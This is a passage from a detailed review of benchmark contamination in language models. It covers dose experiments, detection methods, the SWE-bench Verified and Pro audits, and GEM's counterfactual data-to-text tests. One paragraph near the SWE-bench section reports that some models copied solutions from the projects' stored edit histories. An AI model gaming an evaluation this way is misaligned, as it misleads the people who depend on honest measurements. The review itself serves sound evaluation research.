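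The effect also depended on when the model saw the examples. In German-to-English translation with 100 copies of each example, a spike of about 70 BLEU points shrank to about 40 after roughly 100,000 more training steps. Copies spread evenly through the data, as they would be in a shuffled web crawl, had the largest effect by the end of training. For Yoruba, Wolof and Achinese, which Kocyigit and colleagues had otherwise left out of the pretraining data, the larger model still scored below 2 BLEU with 100 copies. A model apparently needs some knowledge of a language before it can use memorised translations.

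Kocyigit and colleagues had the resources to test only one starting point and one data order for each model size, so the results for individual language pairs are less reliable than the averages.

### Copies of a maths test

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, varied the dose over a much wider range with smaller models. They trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters from scratch on web text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. The copies replaced other text, so the total amount of training stayed the same for each model size. (The standard scoring software at first marked about 30% of the benchmark's own solutions wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues found the fault by scoring the references, which is a sensible check for any benchmark.)

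Models trained with up to 10 copies solved hardly more problems than clean models did. Scores rose sharply near 100 copies, which amount to about 140 million tokens. That is a fifth of the smallest model's training text but only 2% of the largest model's.

Schaeffer and colleagues then made two altered versions of the test problems, changing only the wording in one and only the numbers, and therefore the answers, in the other. Models that had seen up to 316 copies solved at most 0.02% of the altered problems. But the clean models also solved almost none, so this experiment could not have shown whether contamination helps a model that can already do some mathematics.

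The models had stored something well before their scores moved. Schaeffer and colleagues measured cross-entropy, a loss that is low when a model predicts the reference solutions well. They fitted the losses of the different model sizes to a curve,

$$L(C) = E + C_0\,C^{-\alpha},$$

where $C$ is the amount of computation spent on training and $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation. For clean training data, $E$ was 3.59. Almost all the models that had seen even one copy of the test set had a lower loss than that. The limit is an extrapolation from five small models, but the gap between loss and score is informative in itself. A benchmark score can stay flat while a model absorbs the test set, because a slightly better prediction of each word is not enough to produce a correct solution.

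Further training on fresh text diluted the copies of the test set and weakened their effect. Fine-tuning on MATH's own training set reduced the test loss for models that had seen fewer than 10 copies but increased it for models that had seen more. On renumbered problems, however, fine-tuning reduced the loss in 14 of 17 cases. The contaminated models were learning something useful about mathematics while forgetting the test solutions, so a drop in test score after fine-tuning can be a good sign.

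### Staying on the memorised path

To recite a solution, a model has to choose the right token at every step. If it gives the correct token at position $t$ a probability $p_t$, the probability of reciting all $T$ tokens is the product of these values. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the loss at each position, $-\ln p_t$, usually followed

$$L_t \approx E + A\,t^{-\alpha},$$

with different constants from those in the first curve. Adding up the losses gives the approximate probability of reciting the whole solution:

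$$P(T) \approx \exp\left(-E\,(T-1) - \frac{A}{1-\alpha}\left(T^{1-\alpha}-1\right)\right).$$

Suppose the loss is a constant 0.01, so that $E = 0.01$ and $A = 0$. The model recites a 100-token solution with probability 0.37 and a 400-token one with probability 0.02. If $E = 0$ and the loss falls slowly, with $A = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the probabilities for those lengths are 0.17 and 0.02. If the loss falls faster, with $\alpha = 2$, the probability stays near 0.9 however long the solution is, because each correct token makes the next one nearly certain.

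These probabilities apply when the model samples at a temperature of 1. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely one. It can then reproduce a memorised solution even if the right tokens have probabilities slightly below 1, as long as each is still the most likely. Scores were steady up to a temperature of about 0.56. Between 0 and 1, they fell by a factor of 40 for models trained on 1,000 copies, down to the level of clean models, but only halved for models trained on 10 copies or fewer.

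Raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 1 reduced accuracy more on long solutions. For the largest model with 316 copies, accuracy fell by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens. Data-to-text references are too short to offer much protection against recitation. The sentence about Shepard's birthplace and occupation has only 13 words, so a model could recite it with few chances to make a mistake.

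### An answer tied to a key

In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) designed tasks whose answers a model could learn only from training. Each of the 2,048 tasks is a short database query or Python function with one value missing, such as a threshold. The model receives an arbitrary key and four candidate values. A private registry determines which value belongs to the key, so a model that has not learned the registry can only guess. Singh ran each program with every candidate to make sure that exactly one was fully correct.

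Singh then trained pairs of adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to an existing model. One adapter in each pair learned the keys and values for half the tasks, and the other learned those for the other half. Every task was therefore familiar to one adapter and new to its partner, so familiar and new tasks did not differ in difficulty. Each key appeared with its value 64 times, 32 in each of two formats.

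| Model and task | New tasks | Familiar tasks | Gain in points | Gain after paraphrase | Gain after renaming fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, database queries | 24.8% | 28.1% | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | 7.2 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, database queries | 25.0% | 35.7% | 10.7 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

Accuracy on new tasks was almost exactly the 25% expected from guessing. If a model either recalled an answer or guessed, the gains mean it recalled between 4% and 14% of the answers. The differences between the rows are hard to interpret, partly because Singh used a temperature of 1.8 for Gemma's database queries and 0.7 for everything else.

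Paraphrasing hardly changed the gains, as one would expect, because the key stayed the same in every version. An entity-fact pair works the same way, since an input about Alan Shepard contains his name however it is worded. But renaming the fields of the database or the Python records reduced the gain in two of the four cases, so those models had also tied some answers to other features of the task.

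The experiment measures the effect of deliberate, concentrated training on multiple-choice answers. Singh trained only one adapter for each half of the tasks in each row, so the reported confidence intervals don't cover variation between training runs.

### The same problem in other words

The most ambitious of these studies, *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026), looked for contamination that nobody had planted. The researchers searched the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish that data, for semantic duplicates, which are training items equivalent in content to a test item but worded differently. They call training on such items soft contamination. The search covered all the post-training data and 1% of the pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes in total.

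They compared embeddings to find the training items closest to each test item, then had a language model judge whether the two were duplicates, meaning that learning to solve the training item would be enough to solve the test item. One problem in MBPP, a benchmark of simple programming exercises, is to write a Python function that computes the volume of a sphere, and the training data contained a function in another language that does so. Another problem is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Its duplicate is to find the largest sum of any run of numbers in a list. The binary string problem is a case of the list problem if each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1.

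Every MBPP test problem had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the test problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. In 43% of the sampled pairs for MBPP and 63% for CodeForces, the wording differed enough to hide a shared algorithm.

Standard filters removed very few of these pairs. Spiesberger and colleagues tried the published procedures of several AI developers, along with MinHash and methods designed for computer code. The most effective single filter, a search for 50-character matches that OpenAI used for GPT-4, removed 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.3% of the MBPP pairs. Together, the filters removed 10.9% and 0.6%. Nearly all the filters that developers have disclosed compare strings, so they can't detect a rewritten problem.

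The search also turned up exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test puzzles in the ZebraLogic benchmark in Olmo 3's post-training data. Olmo 3's developers had reported results on ZebraLogic and have since corrected the mistake.

The coverage figure for CodeForces is less reliable than the one for MBPP. For about 90% of MBPP problems, the single closest match was already a duplicate. This was true of only 28% of CodeForces problems, and the figure reached 76% when the judge examined up to 100 matches from each of the five training datasets. Examining more matches creates more chances for a mistake. If a judge wrongly accepted 1% of unrelated pairs, a problem with no real duplicate would have a 63% chance of acquiring a false one from 100 independent matches. A second model rechecked the accepted pairs, which should have removed many of these errors, and the judge also missed some real duplicates.

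It is also debatable whether all of this is contamination. MBPP consists of exercises for beginners, and any large collection of programming lessons will show how to compute a volume or pick out the even numbers in a list. A filter strict enough to remove every such lesson would remove much of what a model needs to learn to program. The line between a particular exercise and a general technique is blurry, as is the line between facts and vocabulary in data-to-text generation.

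### Gains on problems without a duplicate

Spiesberger and colleagues next fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in a benchmark and tested it on both halves. They did this for MBPP, ZebraLogic and the murder mysteries in MuSR, which are generated from logical outlines. The training items included step-by-step reasoning written by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. Where there were several kinds of semantic duplicate, the table shows the kind that gave the highest score on the seen half.

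| Accuracy (%) | MuSR | ZebraLogic | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 66.0 | 36.9 | 46.4 |
| Exact copies: seen half | 87.9 | 48.4 | 63.0 |
| Exact copies: unseen half | 87.3 | 43.4 | 48.8 |
| Semantic duplicates: seen half | 87.5 | 39.2 | 55.1 |
| Semantic duplicates: unseen half | 87.9 | 36.2 | 53.6 |
| Related benchmark, before | 28.3 | 50.1 | 55.3 |
| Related benchmark, after semantic duplicates | 29.8 | 49.3 | 67.0 |

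On MuSR, scores rose as much on unseen mysteries as on seen ones, but barely changed on a related set of detective puzzles. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, because the gain extends across a benchmark but not to similar benchmarks. Training on material merely similar to MuSR changed the score by less than three points, so a shared topic can't account for the gain.

The evidence for the word "shallow" is weak. Olmo 3 scored near chance on the detective puzzles, which may have been too hard to show any improvement. ZebraLogic's related benchmark consists of science questions rather than logic puzzles. In the third case, the gain did transfer, since semantic duplicates of MBPP raised the score on HumanEval, another programming benchmark, by nearly 12 points. ZebraLogic's unseen half was also partly seen, because of the copies in Olmo 3's training data.

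MuSR's result is easier to understand if we treat it as coming from an ordinary random split. All its mysteries come from the same generator, and so do the synthetic duplicates. Training on the duplicates is therefore like training on a random half of MuSR and testing on the other half, except that the model's developers might not know they had done it. Comparing this model with one that had no such training would be unfair, even if neither had memorised an answer.

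To estimate the effect of a realistic dose, Spiesberger and colleagues mixed 500 semantic duplicates into 10,000 fine-tuning examples, four for each of 125 mysteries. After ten passes, accuracy on the unseen mysteries was higher than after clean fine-tuning for all three models they tried:

- Olmo-3-7B: 62.4% against 51.0%
- Qwen3-8B: 68.9% against 59.0%
- Qwen3.5-9B: 74.7% against 63.3%

For Olmo, part of the gap arose because the clean version's score fell by more than six points during the second half of training.

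The dose is open to doubt. Spiesberger and colleagues derived it from MBPP, where 40% of a sample from the closest 0.1% of training items were duplicates, or 4 in every 10,000 training items for each test problem. Over MBPP's 257 test problems, that rate would make about a tenth of the training data duplicates of MBPP, unless many training items match several problems at once. They found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the data they searched. The experiment shows that a few hundred reworded items can raise a score by about ten points when they make up 5% of the fine-tuning data, but it didn't measure how often this happens by accident.

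### When gains survive rewording

Schaeffer and colleagues found that contaminated scores collapsed when questions were reworded, but Singh did not. Some results between these extremes help to explain the difference. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, analysed the answers of 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. They compared accuracy on original and paraphrased questions, then subtracted the same difference for a clean model, because a paraphrase can make a question harder for any model.

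Models trained on the original questions did 6 to 23 points better on the original wording, depending on the dose. Models trained on the paraphrases did 9 points worse on the original wording than on the paraphrases, but 33 points better on the paraphrases than on newly written questions. This suggests that they still did about 24 points better on the original wording, which they had not trained on, than on new questions.

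| Study | Models | Training material | Gain after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schaeffer and colleagues | 34–344 million parameters | Identical copies of problems and solutions | None |
| Xiao and Cheng | 7 billion | Test questions or paraphrases of them | Some lost, some kept |
| Singh | 7 and 31 billion | Keys with their values | Almost all kept |
| Spiesberger and colleagues | 7–9 billion | Reworded problems with solutions | Extended to problems without a duplicate |

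What the models memorised explains much of this. Singh's models only had to recognise a key that every paraphrase preserved. The models of Schaeffer and colleagues had memorised the sequence of words that followed a particular problem. Changing the numbers made the memorised answer wrong, so recalling it could not have helped. When only the words changed, the answer was still correct, but the text the models had learned to continue was gone.

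Model size probably matters for that second kind of change. A model can use a stored answer to a reworded problem only if it can match the two versions by meaning, and the smallest models may not be capable enough to do so. Llama-2's partial success is consistent with this. But the models also differed in their training, so none of the four studies isolates the effect of size.

The number and variety of copies may matter as well. Training on hundreds of identical copies rewards a model for storing exact wording, while training on several versions of one problem rewards it for storing what they have in common. On MBPP, exact copies raised accuracy by 16.6 points on the seen half and 2.4 on the unseen half, while semantic duplicates raised it by 8.7 and 7.2. This hints at such an effect, but with only about 210 problems in each half, the difference between the two gains on unseen problems could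 easily be chance. A better test would train models of several sizes on the same number of identical or varied copies, then score them all on the same reworded problems.

### Rankings and frontier models

Contamination changes the order of models on a leaderboard only if some gain more from it than others. Xiao and Cheng also compared rankings of 47 public models on the original and paraphrased questions of four benchmarks. The rank correlation was 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. A model they had deliberately contaminated fell 17 places in the ranking for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when the questions were paraphrased.

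Because the comparison can't rule out uneven gains that persist after paraphrasing, Xiao and Cheng repeated it with newly written questions and still found a correlation of 0.972. The models were from the Llama 3 and Qwen1.5 generation, so the result is weak evidence about models trained since then on far more synthetic and rewritten data.

None of these experiments shows how much contamination raises the scores of frontier models. The largest model contaminated during pretraining had 8 billion parameters. Researchers contaminated two larger models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 31B, only after pretraining, the first by fine-tuning and the second through adapters. The trends at small scale also suggest opposite effects for frontier models, which are larger and train on a great deal of text. In the translation experiments, larger models gained more from the same test examples, but in the experiments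 by Schaeffer and colleagues, more training on fresh text reduced the effect.

Some training runs for Meta's Llama 4 used 30 trillion tokens, according to Spiesberger and colleagues. In a corpus of that size, one copy of MATH's test set would account for about one token in 21 million. Reaching the 2% share at which the 344-million-parameter model's scores rose sharply would take more than 400,000 copies. Smaller shares can also raise scores. Kocyigit and colleagues found a substantial increase after adding 100 copies of their translation examples, which would make up only 0.03% of the training data even if each example had 100 tokens.

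A model's ability also limits how much exposure can raise its score. A model that can already solve 95% of a benchmark's problems can gain at most five points from remembering the answers, while a small model that solves almost none can gain nearly a hundred. This limit offers less protection when the metric is BLEU, because a model that already writes correct sentences can still score higher by reciting the references.

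## Finding out whether a model has seen the test

In most of those experiments, the researchers put the test items in the training data themselves, so they knew what each model had seen. An evaluator testing a released model has to find this out. The available methods depend on whether the evaluator can search the training data, read the probabilities the model gives to each word, or only read its answers. Any of these methods can flag an item the model never saw or miss one it did.

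### Searching the training data

Developers can search their own training data for test items. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes how OpenAI did this for GPT-3. The company had tried to remove benchmark items before training, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. Instead, it flagged every test item that shared a run of 13 words with the pretraining data, then scored the model again on the remaining, clean items. A much lower score on the clean items than on the full test would suggest that exposure had inflated the full score.

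The search produced many false alarms. It flagged more than 90% of the items in three reading-comprehension benchmarks, but in every match that Brown and colleagues inspected, the training data contained only the passage, not the question or answer. It also flagged 25% of a German-to-English translation test set, but none of those sentences appeared next to their translations. Having the two together is what raised scores in the experiments by Kocyigit and colleagues.

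Comparing the clean score with the full score also understates the difference between clean and flagged items. If a share $f$ of the items is flagged, then

$$\text{full} - \text{clean} = f \times (\text{flagged} - \text{clean}).$$

On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the flagged share $f$ was 29% and the clean score was 3 points below the full score, so the model must have scored about 10 points higher on flagged items than on clean ones. If only 5% of items had been flagged, the same difference would have raised the full score just half a point above the clean score. The difference may not come from memorisation. A model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, showed a similar drop, so Brown and colleagues suspected that the flagged items were easier.

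Word matching also misses paraphrases, as Hartill and colleagues point out. Developers don't always search all their training data, either. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) reports that Olmo 3's developers removed benchmark matches from the data for later training stages but not from the pretraining data. Outsiders usually can't search at all, because most developers don't publish their training data.

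### Judging by the model's probabilities

A membership test uses a model's own probabilities to guess whether a text was in its training data. Min-K% Prob, which Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, assumes that an unfamiliar text will contain a few words the model finds very unlikely, while a familiar one will contain fewer. Let $E$ be the $K$% of tokens in a text $x$ with the lowest probabilities. The score is their average log-probability,

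$$\text{Min-}K\%(x) = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{x_i \in E} \log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

and a high score suggests that the model has seen the text. Suppose a text has ten tokens and $K$ is 20. If the two least likely tokens have probabilities of 0.01 and 0.001, the score is −5.8. If the model has memorised the text and gives them 0.5 and 0.2, the score is −1.2.

*Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that a new text made of common words can also score high. A later version, Min-K%++, adjusts for how predictable each position is, but it needs the probability of every word in the vocabulary, which closed models don't provide.

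Researchers measure such tests by their AUC, the probability that a random training text scores higher than a random new one. Guessing gives 0.5. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried several tests on models with up to 12 billion parameters and found that they barely beat guessing in most settings. They attribute this to models being trained on a huge dataset for only a few passes, and to new texts often sharing a lot of wording with training texts. Another method trains many extra models for comparison, which takes much more computation. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, found that even this method's AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

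Weak evidence about single items can add up over a whole benchmark. One method, LLM Dataset Inference, compares the scores of suspect items with those of similar items known to be new. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried it on four small models with published training data, and it was right in 28 of 32 cases. But if the comparison items differ in style or topic, that difference alone can look like exposure. Another method, CoDeC, checks whether showing the model one item from a dataset makes other items more predictable, on the theory that this helps less if the model has already trained on the dataset. It reported exposure in all 32 cases, including the 16 in which the models had not trained on the data. Across the whole study of three methods and 25 models, 201 of 335 results were correct.

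A finding of "no evidence" may also just mean that the audit was too small. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, estimate how many items an audit needs. Let $\alpha$ be the share of items the model has seen, and let $e$ be the difference between the average scores of seen and unseen items, in standard deviations of the unseen ones. To detect exposure 80% of the time with a 5% risk of a false alarm, an audit needs roughly

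$$m \approx \left(\frac{2.49}{\alpha\, e}\right)^2$$

items. Suppose $e$ is 0.2, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.56 if the scores are normally distributed. An audit of 1,000 items then reaches 80% only if the model has seen at least 39% of them. If it has seen a tenth, the audit detects this about 16% of the time. The formula is only a guide, since in trials by Shihab and colleagues it proved unreliable at small sample sizes, and estimating $e$ requires some items that the model is known to have seen.

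### Preferring the published order

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) tests for contamination without comparison items by using the order of the items in a benchmark file. If that order is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file should not systematically assign it a higher probability than any other order, but one trained on the file may have learned which item follows which.

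The test cuts the file into 50 pieces. For each piece, it subtracts the average log-probability over many shuffled orders from the log-probability of the published order. It then checks whether the mean difference exceeds zero by more than chance would explain. The risk of a false alarm is known in advance, which is rare among these methods.

To measure how much the test misses, they trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text and ten test sets. The test detected all seven sets that appeared at least 10 times in the training data, but none of the three that appeared once. In another experiment, it became reliable at about four copies. It can also miss a benchmark if the training data contained it in reworded form or in a different order.

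The guarantee against false alarms fails if the order of the items carries information. The test flagged 14 of the 57 files in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, with models that could not have seen them. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) used the same test to report contamination of several multilingual datasets in three 7-billion-parameter models. One of these datasets, XQuAD, has several questions about each passage. If its file keeps these questions together, even a model that had never seen it could assign a higher probability to the published order than to a shuffled one. A data-to-text file sorted by topic would have the same problem. Oren and colleagues therefore ask dataset creators to shuffle the items before publication and to say they did so.

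### Asking the model to finish an item

An evaluator who can see only a model's outputs can show it the start of a test item and check whether it writes the rest. Anand cites other researchers' finding that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500 (a set of competition problems), completed 54.6% of the problems word for word.

A model can also complete a text because the ending is obvious. Anand measured how often this happens, using seven models and 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition. The 2026 problems were newer than all seven models. With 40% or 60% of a problem as the prompt, no model completed one exactly. With 80%, exact completions rose to 8.6%, mostly because AIME problems tend to end with a short request such as "Find m+n". Looser matching produced some false positives even at 60%.

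This makes the method unsuitable for most data-to-text references. The first 60% of the sentence about Shepard's birthplace and occupation is "Alan Shepard was born in New Hampshire and", which leaves five words for the model to complete. A model that knows who Shepard was might well write "served as a test pilot" without having seen WebNLG. Anand suggests requiring at least 15 remaining words.

Comparing several models on the same item helps separate recall from guessing. Anand counted a match only if models from other families failed to complete the item. On MATH-500, this cut the match rate from 22.6% to 11.4% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and to under 2% for the five models outside the Qwen2.5-Instruct family.

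Two of those five had been fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Math models on the outputs of a stronger model. If the parent models did memorise MATH-500, the fine-tuned models may have kept some of the benefit while losing the ability to recite the problems. Nobody has tested this directly, but finding no memorisation in a fine-tuned model is weak evidence about what its parent was trained on.

### Guessing a hidden option

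For multiple-choice tests, an evaluator can hide one of the wrong options and ask the model to write it. The question and the right answer don't determine the wording of a wrong option, so an exact match suggests recall. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) tried this with six models on 513 MMLU questions. In a separate task, they hid one word of the question. They flagged a question if the model reproduced at least half the words of the option or the exact missing word. On average, this flagged 72.5% of the questions, whereas a web search found 13.8% of them online with their answers.

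The 72.5% is weak evidence of memorisation. A missing word is often easy to guess from the rest of a sentence, and wrong options often share words with the other options. The models reproduced only 14.2% of the hidden options exactly. Reddy and Karmakar compared their results with random guessing, but included no newly written questions to show how often a competent model would succeed without having seen the question. One of the models, DeepSeek-R1, never produced an exact match, which they interpret as a distinct kind of memorisation. It also answered only 29.2% of ordinary MMLU questions correctly in their tests, barely better than guessing among four options, so the software may have misread its answers.

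Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, did include new questions. They tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 using only short or mathematical options. The models guessed a small percentage of hidden options in the new questions and far more in three published benchmarks. This is better evidence of exposure, though the published benchmarks may also have more predictable options, such as evenly spaced numbers. (Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the new questions, which if anything should have helped it guess their options.)

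Training on a translated test can raise a model's scores on the original without these methods detecting it. Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, fine-tuned four small models on Arabic translations of MMLU's test questions and tested them in English. All four improved, with Mistral-7B rising from 57.7% to 69.0%. Guessing a hidden option gave a clear signal for only one model after heavy exposure, and the AUC of Min-K%++ stayed between 0.33 and 0.44. The models with more Arabic data also had more training overall, which may explain part of the gain. Abbas and colleagues report no comparison with models trained on the English test questions, so it is unclear whether translation made the detectors fail or they would have failed anyway.

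### Canary strings

A benchmark's creator can make detection easier by putting a canary string, a long random identifier, in every file. Developers can then discard any document that contains it. If a model can reproduce the string, at least one such document was in its training data.

A canary string has to be added before publication, so it can't protect benchmarks already in circulation, as *Excess Separability* (2026) notes. It also works only if developers filter for the string and people who copy the items copy the string too. In data-to-text generation, a canary can keep the pairing of inputs with references out of the training data, but not Wikipedia's account of Alan Shepard.

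### Fixes recited from memory

SWE-bench Verified was the standard test of programming ability until contamination and faulty grading undermined it. It has 500 tasks from 12 public Python projects. Each task gives the model a description of a real bug or missing feature and the code from before a human fixed it. The model changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit in which GPT-5 questioned other models. GPT-5 received each task's description, hidden tests and reference fix, and had 15 turns to get GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview to reveal these details. One judge model rated how much each answer revealed, another checked that GPT-5 had not given the details away, and people reviewed the examples OpenAI published.

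All three models recited details of some tasks. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact condition that a fix had added to Django, a web framework. Claude quoted a comment from the changed code word for word. Gemini, given only a task's identifier, wrote out the reference fix, including the line numbers. OpenAI concluded that every model it tested had been trained on at least some of the problems and solutions.

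It did not publish how many tasks the models could recite. The models may also be recalling the projects' public code rather than copies of the benchmark. With SWE-bench, either source can give a model the answer. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) calls exposure to a benchmark's source material "derivative contamination" and points out that keeping the benchmark private would not prevent it.

The best evidence that recall affected scores comes from 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible but GPT-5.2 solved. In one, the hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly mention. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. If exposure explained all 31 successes, it would have added 6.2 percentage points to the model's score, though some may have been good guesses.

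### Tests that fail correct answers

In a separate part of the audit, OpenAI looked for faulty tasks. It selected 138 that its earlier model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation, such as a function name that the description never mentions, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description leaves out.

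These percentages apply only to the 138 difficult tasks, so they amount to about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass those and all the others were sound, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so the slowdown in progress that prompted the audit could partly reflect this limit. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which had estimated an error rate of 5–10%, now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

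Contamination can raise scores, while faulty tests can lower them. For example, a test may reject correct code from a programmer who hasn't seen the original fix because it uses a different function name, but a model that has memorised the fix can reproduce the expected name. The two effects can partly cancel out in the total score. They also interact, because memorising the fix helps most when the task description is incomplete.

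OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, where its probing had found fewer and milder cases of recall. It later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Software agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). Nobody reviewed the unflagged tasks in the same depth, so the true number could be higher. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives the example of a task whose description specified one space while the hidden test required two. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an independent audit of the full set, which found that 15–24% of the tasks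 could not be solved without guessing or memorising what the maintainers had written.

Some faults raise scores instead. Tests that check too little let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers found this to be the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. The best models passed 80.3% of all tasks. If 27.4% are broken, 72.6% are sound, so models must have passed at least 56 broken tasks, or 7.7% of the benchmark. With the engineers' count of broken tasks, the minimum is 14.4%. Each minimum is higher than the share of tasks with weak tests in the same count, so models must also have passed some tasks whose tests were too strict or whose descriptions were incomplete or misleading. They could have done so by guessing well, remembering the fix or looking it up.

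The Decoder reports that in June the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index because some models had copied solutions from the projects' stored edit histories. None of the methods above would detect this, because the answer is in the test environment rather than the training data. When Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified, it deletes the later edit history and blocks network access.

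### Exposure without a higher score

Even proven exposure to test items may not affect a model's score. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) searched the web for the items of six multiple-choice benchmarks and flagged between 1% and 47% of the items in each. Models generally scored significantly higher on the flagged items in ARC and HellaSwag, but hardly any higher on those in MMLU. GPT-3's training data contained a substantial part of LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, yet its score on the items not found in that data was within 0.5% of its score on the whole test.

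Some estimates of how much contamination raises test scores are based on the assumption that it raises them. Reddy and Karmakar report that contamination raised accuracy on MMLU's science and mathematics questions by 5.4 points. To get this figure, they multiplied the models' accuracy (0.74) by the share of questions found online (0.181) and a fixed factor of 0.4. This calculation would give the same result even if the models had never used anything they memorised.

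OpenAI states that models are more likely to solve tasks they saw in training, but gives no success rates for recited and unrecited tasks. Even those rates would be hard to interpret, because online discussion of a well-known Django bug may make it easier both to recite and to fix. To measure how much seeing a task in training helped, an evaluator would have to retrain the model without that task or test it on new tasks of the same difficulty.

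## Testing on fresh, altered and invented inputs

Few evaluators can retrain a large model without the data for a suspect task, so most have to test it on something it can't have seen. They can write new items, collect them from recent material, change old ones, or invent facts. These methods don't require knowing what the training data contained, but like a stricter split, they can make the test harder or easier as well as less familiar.

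### One fact in three versions

In 2024, GEM ran a data-to-text competition with altered and invented inputs. The organisers expected most teams to use large language models and supplied no training data. GEM's *Shared Task* (2024), the call for entries, treats all of WebNLG as already seen, including test inputs whose entities do not appear in its training set, because the whole dataset had been online for three years.

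The organisers therefore made three versions of every input, which Mille, Sedoc and colleagues (2024), in *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation and Summarization*, describe. One triple looks like this:

| Version | Triple |
|---|---|
| Factual | (Barack Obama, birthYear, 1961) |
| Counterfactual | (Lady Gaga, birthYear, 1961) |
| Fictional | (Wonyer Lator, birthYear, 4397) |

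In the counterfactual version, a program swaps each entity for another of the same type, such as a person for a person or a date for a date. In the fictional version, a language model invents the names and values. Both versions keep the original relations. If the input gives Obama's birth year as 1961, a system that outputs 1961 may have read the year there or remembered it. If the altered input gives 1961 as the birth year of Lady Gaga, who was born in 1986, a system that outputs 1961 must have read it there.

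There were six test sets, made up of three versions each of two collections of inputs. One collection came from WebNLG's 2020 test set and had 1,779 inputs. The organisers built the other from 1,800 new sets of facts about randomly chosen people in Wikidata. None of the 74 Wikidata relations came from WebNLG, though 17 had a direct equivalent in DBpedia, the source of WebNLG's facts.

For the human evaluation reported in *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation* (Sedoc, Mille and colleagues, 2025), the organisers drew 180 inputs from each test set, 30 of each size from two triples to seven. At least two people gave each output four ratings from 1 to 7, for stating everything in the input, adding nothing to it, being grammatical and reading well. The organisers told them to compare the text with the input, whether or not the input was true. To qualify, raters had to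 spot deliberate errors in practice texts, and only 15% of the candidates for English passed.

Six systems entered both halves of the competition in English. The table shows their average ratings for adding no unsupported information and for grammar, with WebNLG and Wikidata inputs combined.

| System | Adds nothing: factual | Counterfactual | Fictional | Grammar: factual | Counterfactual | Fictional |
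|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaarLST (prompted Mixtral) | 5.88 | 5.33 | 5.76 | 6.18 | 5.95 | 5.99 |
| DipInfo-UniTo (fine-tuned Mistral) | 5.82 | 5.54 | 5.43 | 6.07 | 5.81 | 5.68 |
| DCU-NLG-PBN (fine-tuned Mistral) | 5.52 | 5.09 | 5.32 | 6.06 | 5.67 | 5.65 |
| OSU CompLing (fine-tuned Llama 2) | 4.91 | 4.49 | 4.28 | 5.54 | 4.97 | 4.94 |
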